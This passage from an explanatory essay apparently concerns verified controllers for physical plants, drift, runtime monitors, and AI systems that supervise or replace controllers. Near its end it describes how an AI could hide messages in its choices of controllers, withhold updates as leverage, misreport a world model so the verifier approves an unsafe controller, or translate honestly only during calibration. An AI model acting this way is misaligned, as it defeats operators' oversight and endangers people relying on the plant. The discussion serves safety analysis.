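| None, one translation | 88.5% | 22.7% | 26% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 22.9% | 26% |
| 20% | 86.3% | 16.4% | 19% |
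| 15% | 84.6% | 13.5% | 16% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | No controllers issued |

The limit applies to all requirements, including those for which the program abstains. The last column matters more to someone who has received a controller, but the theorem doesn't bound it. With the limit at 15%, about 16% of the issued controllers were unguaranteed.

With the limit at 10%, the program stayed within it only by never issuing a controller. Asking the model again evidently has limited value. With all ten translations instead of just the most common reading, the formula covered 82% of the requirements, up from 73%. If the model misreads a sentence the same way every time, combining its answers doesn't help. An error rate of 13.5% would be far too high for most safety-critical plants.

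The bound assumes exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration cases and the new case, along with the model's translations of them, carries no information. This holds if the new requirement comes from the same source as the calibration set. It can fail if a different operator writes in another style, users begin to ask for more complicated behaviour, or the AI company updates its model. The theorem also applies to one fixed plant, so engineers would need new calibration cases for a different vehicle. The bound limits the average risk across requirements, so the risk for an unusually ambiguous one could be much higher.

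The intended formulas in the calibration set must also be right, but people reviewed only some of the benchmark's pairs. An AI that translated faithfully during calibration and dishonestly afterwards would also break the exchangeability assumption, and the calibration results would not reveal it.

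## Which control tasks can be handed to a controller verified in advance?

A controller verified in advance suits a task if engineers can write equations for the system being controlled, bound the error in those equations, measure the system's state and express the harm to be avoided as a formula. Stabilizing an aircraft meets these conditions. A general computer-using assistant doesn't, because the results of its actions depend on people and software that nobody can model. For many tasks in between, engineers can verify only part of the job.

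### What a proof needs from the task

The verifier computes where the plant could go next, so it needs the plant's equations and a bound on their error. A correct bound can still be too loose to prove anything useful. Suppose gusts push the toy plant by up to w each second in either direction. The actuator's strongest push is 1, so a controller can stop x from growing only up to x = 5(1 - w). With w = 0.2, the envelope ends at 4. With w = 1, the gusts can cancel the actuator completely, so no controller can guarantee anything. An engineer who is unsure about the gusts and picks w = 1 to be safe therefore can't get a proof.

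The controller acts on measurements, so the sensors have to determine the state to within a known error. The specification can use only quantities in the model. If the model tracks only a car's position and speed, the specification can prohibit collisions but not carsickness.

The plant also has to be predictable from the time the controller acts until a later action can correct any error. A controller that keeps measuring can work with much shorter-range predictions than a fixed plan, because it corrects each error while it is small.

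Finally, the assumptions may fail, so the plant needs a safe state or a backup controller that can take over. Stopping can be a safe state for a car, but not for an aircraft in flight. The model of the plant also has to stay accurate until someone checks or updates it.

Dalrymple's ARIA thesis gives seven criteria for choosing the first applications, two of which overlap with these conditions. The problem should be "known in principle", meaning that neither missing science nor the difficulty of measuring in enough detail is a main obstacle. It should also be "predictable in principle", meaning that small initial differences don't swamp the outcome. Dalrymple prefers problems where "there's just a lot of moving parts".

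The other five mostly concern whether a demonstration would be convincing and worthwhile. The problem should come in sizes ranging from trivial to too large for today's methods. Unreliability should be the current obstacle to automation, and there should be an existing method to compare against. Automated control at large scale should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The data should be free of systematic bias, or the team should have a plan to deal with it.

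None of the seven criteria requires that the harm can be expressed as a formula, that a safe state exists, or that the model stays accurate between updates. The thesis addresses these elsewhere, through specification tools, backup policies and monitors, but a team that chose a task by the seven criteria alone could pick one that no specification fits. The thesis's candidates range from flight dynamics to robots in human environments, which differ greatly in how suitable they are.

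### From aircraft to computer assistants

| Task | First condition to fail | What engineers could still verify |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft attitude | A model that stays valid, for example after icing or damage | Stability over a stated range of speeds and angles |
| Grid frequency | A model that stays valid as generators and solar panels come and go | Frequency limits after any power loss up to a stated size |
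| Insulin dosing | A short horizon, because a dose acts for hours | No dose that could push glucose too low, for a stated range of sensitivity |
| Adaptive cruise control | Bounded behavior, because another car can cut in | No collision with a car ahead that was far enough away at the start |
| City driving | A measurable state, because sensors miss people | Braking in time for people the sensors report |
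| Household robot | A harm that fits into a formula | Limits on speed and force |
| Computer-using assistant | Known dynamics | Limits on files, payments and recipients |

**Aircraft attitude** is the direction an aircraft points and how fast it is turning. The equations for a rotating rigid body are centuries old, and instruments measure the rotation well. A test problem in *Closing the Loop* has six variables, three for orientation and three for rotation rates. A network with three layers of 64 units sets three torques ten times a second, and the verifier has to show that the body avoids a set of unsafe states for three seconds. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a similar problem, with networks trained to imitate a controller that plans ahead by optimization.

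These benchmarks omit aerodynamics. Their controllers command torques directly, whereas the torque from a real control surface depends on airspeed. At half the speed, the same deflection gives roughly a quarter of the torque. Engineers can measure such effects in wind tunnels and flight tests, so they can bound the model's error for an undamaged aircraft. *SOS-based Stability Verification for Saturated INDI Control of Hybrid-VTOL Aircraft* (2026) studies pitch control with limited actuators on a more realistic aircraft model.

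**Grid frequency** is also a good candidate. A European grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. At first it falls at a rate of

50 × P / (2 × H × S)

where P is the missing power, S is the capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their rotation could supply that capacity. Suppose S is 30 GW, H is 4 seconds and a 1 GW power station fails. The frequency falls by 0.21 hertz a second and would reach a limit of 49.5 after 2.4 seconds. Batteries that replace the lost power within one second can prevent this.

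Solar panels have no rotating mass, so a sunny day might reduce the grid's inertia constant, H, to 2 seconds. If the grid then loses 2 GW, the frequency reaches the limit in 0.6 seconds and the batteries act too late. A proof that assumes a higher H doesn't cover this case, so engineers have to keep the values the proof uses for H and the largest possible loss up to date. Dalrymple's thesis lists keeping network models current, for example with new rooftop solar panels, as a separate possible application.

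People add less unpredictability to a power grid than one might expect. Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that verification suits systems in which the law of large numbers smooths out individual behavior. If each of a million households independently has a 10% chance of running a 2 kW kettle, total demand is 200 MW and typically varies by only 0.6 MW. But many people put the kettle on at once when a televised football match ends, so the model has to include a bound on such surges as well as the average.

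**Insulin dosing** requires planning further ahead because a dose keeps working for hours. A glucose sensor provides regular readings, and doctors can state the dangerous levels as numbers. But an ordinary insulin pump can't take a dose back or raise glucose by other means, so stopping the pump is only a weak backup.

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by between 1.5 and 3 mmol/L over four hours, and exercise could lower it by up to 3 more. To keep glucose from falling below 4, the controller has to assume the largest drop from each. At 13, the largest safe dose is (13 - 4 - 3)/3 = 2 units. If the patient turns out to be insensitive to insulin and doesn't exercise, that dose lowers glucose only to 10, which is still high. At 7, the controller can't give any insulin at all. This limit guarantees against low glucose, but a patient might reasonably prefer a less cautious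 controller. The guarantee also depends on knowing the range of insulin sensitivity, which differs between people and changes with illness.

**Adaptive cruise control**, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead, is arguably easier than insulin dosing because its horizon is only a few seconds. To handle the other driver, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a model that allows a set of possible behaviors and checking that the specification holds for all of them, rather than predicting what the driver will do.

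Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The car ahead can brake at any rate up to 9 m/s². The following car reacts after 0.5 seconds and can brake at 6 m/s² or more. In the worst case, it travels 15 m before reacting and another 75 m while braking, while the car ahead stops in 50 m. A gap of more than 15 + 75 - 50 = 40 m is therefore enough, whatever the driver ahead intends. That is a normal distance on a motorway, so the conservative model is useful. The assumption fails first when a third car pulls into the gap 20 m ahead and brakes hard. No controller could guarantee avoiding that collision, so the specification has to exclude this case.

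**City driving** involves the same physics with much less room. Consider a pedestrian who stands c metres from the car's path and might step out at 2 m/s, reaching the path after c/2 seconds. The car is safe if at every moment it can either stop in time or pass before the pedestrian gets there. With a 0.5-second delay and braking of 5 m/s², both the figures used earlier for the braking guard, its speed in m/s can be at most

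10 × (c/2 - 0.5)

With 3 m of clearance, the limit is 10 m/s (36 km/h). With 2 m it is 5 m/s, and with 1 m the car may not pass. Human drivers accept the small risk that a pedestrian on a narrow pavement will step out, but this specification does not allow that risk.

The calculation also assumes that the car knows where everyone is. A camera may miss a person in the dark, and a parked van may block the view of every sensor on the car. If the model assumes there could be a child behind every van, the car has to stop at each one. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a verified driving system with a rulebook for a listed set of scenarios, monitors that check whether the car is still in one of them, and a backup system with a smaller set of rules for when it isn't. They report no results for this design. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that self-driving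 cars still don't come with formal guarantees that they won't crash, despite heavy investment and lives at stake.

A household robot could have verified limits on how fast it moves near people and how hard it presses on them, which would prevent many injuries. But a robot that stays within those limits could still hand someone a glass of bleach instead of water. To distinguish harmful handovers from safe ones, the specification would need variables for what is in the glass, what the person intends to do with it and perhaps their medical history. Dalrymple and colleagues' sketch for household robots includes a requirement that no harm come to people but doesn't define harm. The robot in their sketch also learns continuously, so someone would have to verify it again after each change in its behavior.

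Contact with soft objects is another difficulty, although a model can sometimes be simpler than the physics. Ammann cites Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained entirely in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the soft rubber hitting the ball, but adding three springs to the model made it accurate enough for the robot to beat most people. However, the model had no proven error bound, and a robot that drops a patient does much more damage than one that misses a shot.

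**A computer-using assistant** can measure much of its surroundings exactly, since files and messages are digital. But the effect of an email depends on who reads it and what they do next. Dickson makes this point about chatbots and misinformation. A developer can't know whether a reply will end up in a speech, a social media post or a private message, so it is unclear which part of the world to model. If the model allows the reader to do anything, no email counts as safe to send. Sending an email also has no reliable backup, because nobody can unsend it once someone has read it.

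Engineers can still verify that the assistant never deletes files outside one folder or pays more than £50. These limits are sensible but much weaker than a guarantee that the assistant does no harm.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson mainly argues that a proof applies to symbols, and that people can only estimate how well the symbols describe the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the tool checked only for faults in the program. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the failure risk, according to an analysis Dickson cites. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

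Dickson also argues that guarantees about physical outcomes would be so valuable that many examples would already exist if they were practical. Ammann replies that passenger aviation, railways and self-driving cars already use such methods. ACAS X, at least, supports Dickson, because its proofs cover an idealized encounter and regulators relied mostly on simulation.

Dickson allows that people may get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. That could be enough for a task with fast feedback. The cruise control proof uses a rough model of the other driver and covers only the next few seconds, and the car can repeat the check many times a second. Many of Dickson's strongest examples are far harder tasks, such as predicting what a new virus would do to a human body. Ammann also excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular people do, so the two disagree less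 about control than the titles of their articles suggest.

Proponents mainly reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. Ammann gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If this is always true, and the plant is safe at every temperature below 50, nobody needs to know the exact value. Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, commented on Ammann's post that it is "risible" to claim that such bounds can be both sound and informative.

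That is too strong as a general claim. The 40 m gap is informative, and it is sound as long as the stated limits on braking hold. But the pedestrian example illustrates his worry, since with 1 m of clearance the same kind of model forbids the car to pass. The two cases differ in whether the controller can overcome the worst case the model allows, as with the toy plant's gusts. A car with good brakes and a long gap can, and an insulin pump can only by giving small doses, but an email program can't, because its reader might do anything.

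The two sides have the same argument outside control, about machines that make DNA. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that the models the proponents want would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann proposes a much cruder test that checks whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell through the cell's surface proteins. She accepts that this would also block some useful gene therapies. Her test avoids simulating the body, but it would still require correct predictions for every relevant pair of proteins.

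The other reply is that AI can build the models. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft equations, extract facts from scientific papers and look for surprising cases, while people audit the result. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proofs but sees much less evidence that it will help with modeling. Experts have already spent millions of hours on the underlying science, and he doubts that adding many AI experts would bring quick progress.

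AI assistance probably matters most where a system is hard to model because it has so many parts. A grid has thousands of generators, lines and transformers that engineers understand individually, and an AI could help keep the combined model current. In driving, it could help find situations that the engineers forgot. But an AI would need measurements, not just reading, to know how sensitive a patient will be to insulin on a given day or whether a child is standing behind a van. For a household robot, part of the problem is that people haven't agreed on what counts as harm, which more modeling can't settle.

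Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system. These methods could confirm that a pump runs the verified software, but someone would still have to inspect or monitor its valve for wear. Hatfield-Dodds says that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. This seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the model and monitoring can reveal when the model is false.

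### Putting a general AI above a verified controller

If a task fails one of the conditions, engineers can divide the work, as in Du and Chan's category B. A general AI chooses goals, such as a temperature, a destination or a power schedule, and a verified controller carries them out.

On the toy plant, an AI could choose a target r between -4 and 4, and the controller could apply

u = -0.7(x - r) - 0.2r

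cut off at the actuator's limits as before. Near the target, the gap between x and r halves every second. Farther away the actuator may be at its limit, but x still moves towards r without passing it. If x starts within 4.9 of zero, it therefore stays there, even if the AI picks a new target every second.

The proof shows that x stays within 4.9 of zero whatever the AI does, but x settles at r only if the AI keeps r constant for long enough. An AI that keeps switching r between -4 and 4 could wear out the actuator even though x stays within that bound. The proof also doesn't show that r is a sensible target.

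If the AI can switch between goals, the proof has to cover every sequence of goals it is allowed to send, or the controller has to refuse switches that come too soon. Otherwise, switching between goals that are each safe alone can be unsafe. Suppose a plant has two variables and two operating modes. In the first mode, x becomes 2y each second and y becomes 0. In the second, y becomes 2x and x becomes 0. Either mode alone brings the plant to zero within two seconds. But if the plant starts at x = 0 and y = 1 and the AI alternates between the modes every second, starting with the first, the nonzero variable doubles each time, giving x = 2, then y = 4, then x = 8.

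Relying on information from the AI can also undermine a controller's safety guarantee. If an insulin controller gives a larger dose whenever the AI reports a meal, a false report could cause an overdose. The guarantee holds only if every dose is safe even when the report is wrong, but that restriction makes the report much less useful.

Another way to limit the AI is to give it fewer choices. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that a solution is the only correct one, so that an untrusted AI can only deliver it or refuse. Where several solutions are acceptable, she would limit how much information the AI's choice can carry. An AI that picks one of 16 temperature targets each hour sends at most four bits an hour, which makes it hard to hide a message or a complicated plan in its choices. It could still pick a target that is too cold for January, so someone has to check that each of the 16 targets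 is acceptable.

In the grid example, an AI could decide hours ahead which power stations should run, while a verified controller holds the frequency. The frequency guarantee assumes enough charge in the batteries and enough rotating mass in the running generators. An AI that schedules cheap solar power in place of these generators and sells the stored energy would undermine both assumptions without changing the controller. Engineers would therefore also have to verify each schedule, at least to check that it leaves enough reserves. They would have hours to do this, and the check mostly involves adding up the reserves.

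## What happens when the world leaves the verified envelope?

A certificate protects the plant only while the plant behaves as the world model allows. Suppose a bearing in the toy plant wears, so that x grows by 30% a second instead of 20%. If the plant starts at x = 4, well inside the certified range, x now rises to 4.2, 4.46 and then 4.80, and it keeps growing even though the controller pushes at full strength. Engineers use the term "drift" for a change that makes the world model wrong.

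### Four kinds of change

Wear changes the plant. Its surroundings can also change, a sensor can fail, or people can use the controller for a job its designers never considered. The table gives an example of each, with the rule u = -0.7x unchanged.

| What changes | Example on the toy plant | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | The actuator wears and can push with only 0.8 | The true envelope ends at 4 instead of 5 |
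| The environment | Something pushes x up by 0.2 every second | The envelope ends at 4 on one side, and x settles at 0.4 instead of zero |
| A sensor | The sensor sticks at zero | The controller never pushes, so any deviation grows by 20% a second |
| The purpose | Engineers reuse the controller on a plant that grows by 75% a second | Even a small deviation grows by 5% a second |

The worn actuator is the hardest of these to notice. While x is within 1.14 of zero, the controller never commands a push above 0.8, so the plant behaves exactly as it did when new. The operators may learn of the wear only when a large disturbance requires a stronger push than the actuator can deliver.

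Some changes do no harm. If the sensor reads 30% too low, the controller pushes more gently, but the plant still returns to zero from anywhere within 5.

### TCAS and the Überlingen collision

A controller can become less suitable as its environment slowly changes, as happened with TCAS, the collision avoidance system that ACAS X succeeds. Katz and colleagues explain that its designers built TCAS for the aircraft performance and traffic densities of the 1990s. Its rules have changed little since then, but traffic has become denser, and TCAS now issues many nuisance alerts, especially near busy airports where some pilots keep their distance by sight.

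TCAS also depends on an assumption about people, which failed on the night of 1 July 2002, when a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, and Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, found no evidence that it had malfunctioned (*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02*, 2004).

The jets were at the same altitude on crossing courses. The only air traffic controller at work in Zurich noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew had already begun descending and continued, while the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

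The BFU named the late instruction and the Tupolev's maneuver against its TCAS advisory as the immediate causes. It also blamed the way aviation had adopted TCAS. The system is designed for pilots to always follow its advisories, but international rules left the choice to the pilot's judgment, and the Tupolev's flight manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. TCAS can reverse its advice, but its designers restricted reversals because frequent changes could make pilots distrust it, and this encounter never met the conditions for a reversal.

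The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS hadn't reacted. TCAS would presumably have prevented it too if both crews had obeyed it. A proof about either safeguard alone would therefore not have revealed the danger of combining them.

Three months later, BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS whatever an air traffic controller tells them. Such a rule changes pilots' behavior to match what the model assumes. ACAS X's developers also changed the model, by treating the pilot's response as random.

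### Ariane 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The cause was its guidance software, which came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into an integer, and on this flight the number was too large to fit.

According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or large margins would prevent an overflow. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as quickly.

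The error shut down the backup unit and, 0.05 seconds later, the active one, because both ran the same software. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the air tore the rocket apart. The routine that caused the error served no purpose on Ariane 5, but the engineers had kept it so that the software would match Ariane 4's.

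The project's partners agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the unit was never tested with it. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operating restrictions, which is roughly what a verified envelope provides. The Board blamed errors in the software's specification and design. A later analysis, *the ariane flight failure*, disputes this and argues that the engineers had failed to capture what the new rocket and its environment required. The second explanation is more worrying for anyone relying on a proof. A verifier would have rejected the unprotected conversion until someone supplied a limit on horizontal velocity, which would have made that assumption explicit. But if someone had supplied Ariane 4's limit, the verifier would have accepted the code, and the resulting proof would have been valid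 for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5.

Neither the TCAS of 2002 nor Ariane's guidance software had a formal proof of safety, so these cases show how an assumption can fail but not how often verified controllers do. There seems to be no well-documented accident in which a formally verified controller failed because its world model was wrong, but this is weak reassurance because few such controllers are in service. The closest cases are the attacks on verified computer systems that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind when they asked for proofs about hardware.

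### Certifying a range of plants

A proof can cover a range of plants, as it must when engineers can't measure the growth rate exactly. Such a proof, called a robust certificate, can also prepare for drift. For the toy plant, suppose x may grow by anything from 20% to 30% a second. The next state is g·x + u, where g is between 1.2 and 1.3. For any given x and u, the largest deviation occurs at one end of that range, so the verifier needs to check only g = 1.2 and g = 1.3. With g = 1.3 and the actuator at its limit, x falls only if

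1.3x - 1 < x

which requires x to be below 3.33. The certified range therefore shrinks from 5 to 3.33. In return, the proof holds even if g changes every second, because the absolute value of x falls at each step whichever g applies.

Allowing a wider range of g shrinks the envelope. If g can reach 1.5, the envelope ends at 2. If g can reach 1.7, the rule u = -0.7x only holds x where it is at that value, so no certificate of convergence exists for this controller. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, states that "no controller is robust to unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary magnitude".

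If the engineers don't know what range to allow for, they can instead ask how much change a finished controller tolerates. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, do this for sensors that degrade. Given a fixed policy and a minimum acceptable score, their program finds the largest sensor error for which the policy is sure to reach that score. Allowing a larger error never raises the worst-case score, so the program can find this limit by repeatedly halving an interval.

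For the toy plant, the program might search for the lowest percentage of the true value the sensor can show with the plant still settling. At 50%, the plant settles. At 25%, the controller pushes too weakly and the plant runs away, and at 37.5% it settles again. The search closes in on 28.6%, which is a generous margin. Kraske and colleagues report that their method handles problems with tens of thousands of states. However, its strict guarantee requires exact calculations, and the programs they tested use approximate ones.

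### Adapting to the new plant

An adaptive controller estimates the model's error during operation and corrects for it. This could save the plant run by the reused toy controller. When x grows by 75% a second, a deviation of 0.1 under the rule u = -0.7x takes about 53 seconds to pass 1.33, beyond which no controller can recover it. An adaptive controller that learns the new growth rate in that time can switch to u = -1.2x, which shrinks small deviations by 45% a second. But adapting can't help the worn plant at x = 4, where the old controller already pushes at full strength.

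To estimate g, the controller takes the new state, adds back its own push and divides by the old state. Measurement errors make this estimate unreliable near the target. Suppose g is really 1.3 and each reading can be off by 0.05. At x = 2, the estimate is between 1.24 and 1.36, which is good enough to act on. At x = 0.1, it could be anything from 0.5 to 3.6. So when the controller holds the plant close to the target, it is hard to tell whether the plant has changed.

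*Neural Barriers* (2026) tests how filters that modify unsafe actions adapt to model errors that vary over time. One filter trains a neural network alongside the control loop to estimate the error. This filter kept the system safe in the published experiments, as did a fixed filter built to tolerate a bounded error. Another adaptive filter, which updates its estimate at every control step, broke the safety limits, although at first it adapted faster and more smoothly than the network.

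Adaptation alone therefore guarantees nothing. The proof in *Neural Barriers* adds a margin for how wrong the network may be, which makes the controller more cautious. The paper estimates some of the quantities behind it from experiments, so a disturbance unlike those tested could still invalidate the margin.

### Checking whether the model still fits

A monitor can compare the plant with the world model during operation. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, builds such a monitor from the model used in the safety proof. That model usually contains differential equations and unknown quantities, so an aircraft or robot can't run it fast enough to make the comparison. ModelPlex converts the model into arithmetic conditions on two successive sets of measurements and proves the conversion correct. At each cycle, the monitor uses these conditions to check whether the model could have produced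 the change between the two sets.

For the toy plant with g between 1.2 and 1.3, the condition for positive x is

1.2x + u ≤ next x ≤ 1.3x + u

From x = 2 with full push, the next reading must be between 1.4 and 1.6. Suppose wear has raised the growth rate to 35%, which moves the true envelope to 2.86. The plant then goes from 2 to 1.7, which is outside that range, so the monitor raises an alarm while the plant can still recover. If the plant starts at 3 instead, it goes to 3.05. The monitor again raises an alarm at once, but the plant was already beyond recovery before any reading could show it.

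This delay is unavoidable for changes in the plant. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that a monitor between the controller and the actuator can discard a bad command before it has any effect, but can detect a change in the physics only from its results.

The 2018 work also extends ModelPlex to imperfect sensors. With these, a monitor has to accept any reading that measurement error could explain. If readings can be off by 0.05, then after a reading of 3 the toy monitor must accept anything from 2.49 to about 3.02. A plant that now grows by 32% a second would go from 3 to 2.96, which the monitor would accept. While x stays near zero, the plant still fits the model, so no such monitor could detect the worn actuator. Operators would have to test the actuator at full strength from time to time.

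*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with the Simplex monitors that decide when a backup controller takes over. ModelPlex also checks the model's assumptions about the plant, and its monitors come with proofs. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies ModelPlex to robots that stop when their movement doesn't fit the model. This prevents a robot from driving into an obstacle, though someone could still run into the stopped robot.

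*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) checks the certificate itself during operation. At each step, a monitor computes every state the plant could reach within a set time and verifies the certificate only for those states. The paper tests the monitor on a simulated satellite with six state variables that approaches another satellite. An offline verifier had failed to finish checking one of the certificates, a network with eight layers of 16 units, in two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, out of the 100 available. It found violations of this certificate in 5 of 323 runs when it checked four seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead.

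This helps when a certificate is too large to verify in advance, but it protects less against drift. The monitor predicts the satellite's future states from the same model, so if the model is wrong, the monitor may check the wrong states. Henzinger and colleagues add that the fail-safe may react too late if the system is already close to leaving the safe set.

### Finding drift among random disturbances

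If gusts hit the plant at random, one surprising reading proves very little, so a monitor has to collect evidence over many readings. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for certificates whose value needs to fall only on average. It gathers evidence by betting against the certificate.

In their example, a robot climbs a hill. Each step either moves it 0.01 closer to its target or makes it slip back by the same distance, and in the model the chance of a slip is 25%. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by 0.005 a step on average. The monitor starts with, for example, £1 and bets on slips. If it stakes half its money, a slip raises its wealth by 37.5% and a forward step lowers it by 12.5%. If the model is right, these changes cancel out on average.

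The monitor raises an alarm when its money reaches £20. As with the gambler earlier, the chance of ever reaching that amount in a fair game is at most 1 in 20, so the risk of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the monitor runs. If the hill gets slippery and the robot slips half the time, the best stake typically leads to an alarm after about 22 steps. If the chance of a slip rises only to 30%, it takes about 470 steps.

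Small drifts can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. In one simulated system, Giacobbe and colleagues weakened the controller's commands by 20%. Three versions of the monitor each raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 readings, depending on the version. When the commands were only 5% weaker, no version raised an alarm in more than 19 of the 50 runs, although the certificate's condition failed at every reading.

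Drift that appears only in some states is even harder to detect. In a model of a heated building that had lost 8% of its heating, the condition failed in about a quarter of readings. A version of the monitor that gives more weight to past readings from similar states detected this in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 readings, but the other two versions never did. That many readings would take 38 seconds at the X-29's rate of 80 a second. A heating system that takes a reading every 15 minutes would need about 32 days, which may be acceptable if the building is only slightly cold.

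### Handing over control

An alarm helps only if someone or something can act on it. A backup controller is the usual choice, but it needs a proof that covers the changed plant. Ariane's backup and active units both failed, the backup first, because they relied on the same assumption. Two controllers that use different methods could still fail together if their proofs rely on the same wrong model.

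People can recognize situations that nobody modeled, but they are slow. TCAS allows a pilot five seconds to respond. Suppose the toy plant now grows by 30% a second, and the controller switches off at x = 2 and alerts the operator. With no push, x grows to 2.6 and then 3.38, and the plant is lost after two seconds. An operator who needs five seconds can save it only if x is within about 0.9 of zero when the controller stops.

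The old controller should therefore usually keep running until its replacement is ready. The Ariane inquiry reached a similar conclusion. The guidance units had shut down after an error, as their specification required, and the inquiry recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimates instead. This advice doesn't suit every plant. For example, if the toy plant's sensor sticks at zero, the controller will keep running but do nothing.

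The operator also needs to know who is in charge. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had 35 seconds between the TCAS advisory and the collision, which was ample time to climb. They followed the wrong instruction and descended, although a copilot with no assigned duty on that flight twice questioned the descent.

### Could an AI in direct control cope better?

An AI that chooses every action could respond in ways that a fixed controller can't. It might read in a maintenance log that a bearing is worn, connect this with the plant's faster growth, and ask the operators to reduce the load. On the plant that grows by 75% a second, it would have most of a minute to realize that the old rule pushes too weakly, which might be enough time even for a slow language model. But no published experiment appears to have tested a direct-control AI and a verified controller under the same drift, so it is unclear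 how often the AI would respond correctly.

The AI would face the same physical limits and noisy measurements, and the noise could lead it to adapt to a change that hasn't happened. Suppose the toy plant still grows by 20% a second, and at x = 0.1 the AI concludes from two bad readings that g is 3.6. It would then choose u = -3.1x to halve the deviation every second. On the real plant, the deviation would change sign and grow by 90% every second until the actuator was swinging back and forth near its limits. The verified controller would have brought x smoothly to zero.

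Operators can combine the two approaches. A controller with a robust certificate can keep running the plant while an AI investigates the drift and designs a replacement, which must then be verified too. This works best when the drift is slow and still well within the range the certificate covers. If the toy plant's g has reached 1.25 and rises by 0.01 a month, a certificate that covers values up to 1.3 leaves five months to find and verify a replacement.

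## If the AI keeps replacing the controller, is it back in the control loop?

A plant that wears slowly may need a new controller every few months, while a robot that works in a different building each hour may need one for each building. The more often the AI replaces the controller, the more it influences the plant. An AI that delivers a new controller for every control cycle is in effect choosing the actions. At slower rates, its influence depends mainly on what it can't change, such as the specification, the world model and the verifier, and on whether people review each controller before use.

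### From years to seconds

| New controller | Human review | Specification and world model | Time for the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every few years, like an ACAS X table | Committees study each version | People can audit every revision | Months |
| Every month, for a wearing plant | An engineer can study each one | People can still audit a revised model | Days, enough for the slowest proofs described earlier |
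| Every day | A quick look, or only at cases that software flags | Too frequent for audits, so both stay fixed or the AI revises them alone | Hours, enough for a planar drone |
| Every few minutes | None before use | Fixed, apart from numbers that sensors supply | Seconds to minutes, enough for small plants |
| Every second | None | Fixed | Milliseconds, enough to check the next few states |

As the AI replaces the controller more often, human review will probably be the first check that can't keep up, somewhere between monthly and daily replacement. The verifier can keep up with much more frequent replacement. Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor for a simulated satellite that checked the certificate around the current state in under 16 milliseconds, though it covered only the states reachable in the next few seconds.

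An AI that replaces the controller every second is effectively controlling the plant directly. Suppose the toy plant's operators accept any rule u = -kx with k between 0.3 and 2.1, all of which pass verification. At x = 1, the AI can produce a push of -0.5 by delivering k = 0.5. The plant moves to 0.7, where the AI can produce a push of -0.6 by delivering k = 0.857. It is choosing each action within limits, as it would if a gatekeeper checked individual actions. By contrast, an AI that delivers one controller a year has to choose k before it knows which values of x will occur.

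The number of control cycles between replacements therefore matters more than the time between them. The X-29's computers ran through 288,000 cycles an hour, so an AI that replaced the controller every hour would still have been far from controlling the aircraft directly. If a warehouse reorders stock once a week, an AI that replaces the controller every week is controlling the reordering directly.

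Du and Chan treat a language model that adjusts settings at intervals as a second, slower control loop around the fast one. In that sense, the AI is back in a control loop once its choices depend on how the plant has behaved.

### Is the check enough?

One view is that only the check matters. Suppose the specification, world model and verifier stay fixed, and the verifier also confirms that each new controller can take over safely from the plant's current state. Then each controller keeps the plant safe until the next one takes over. This argument holds for any number of replacements and doesn't depend on the AI's motives.

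The opposing view is that an AI can still do a lot through controllers that pass the check. Each choice of controller can carry part of a hidden message, as the choice among 16 temperature targets can. With 1,024 acceptable controllers to choose from, the AI can send ten bits a year if it replaces the controller annually and 864,000 bits a day if it replaces it every second. Operators who rely on frequent updates also give the AI leverage, because it can withhold the next one.

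The AI may also revise the world model, which is a more serious problem. Suppose it wrongly reports that the toy plant's actuator can push with 1.2 instead of 1. In the revised model, the envelope ends at 6 instead of 5, so the verifier correctly accepts a proof for a start at 5.5, but the real plant runs away from there.

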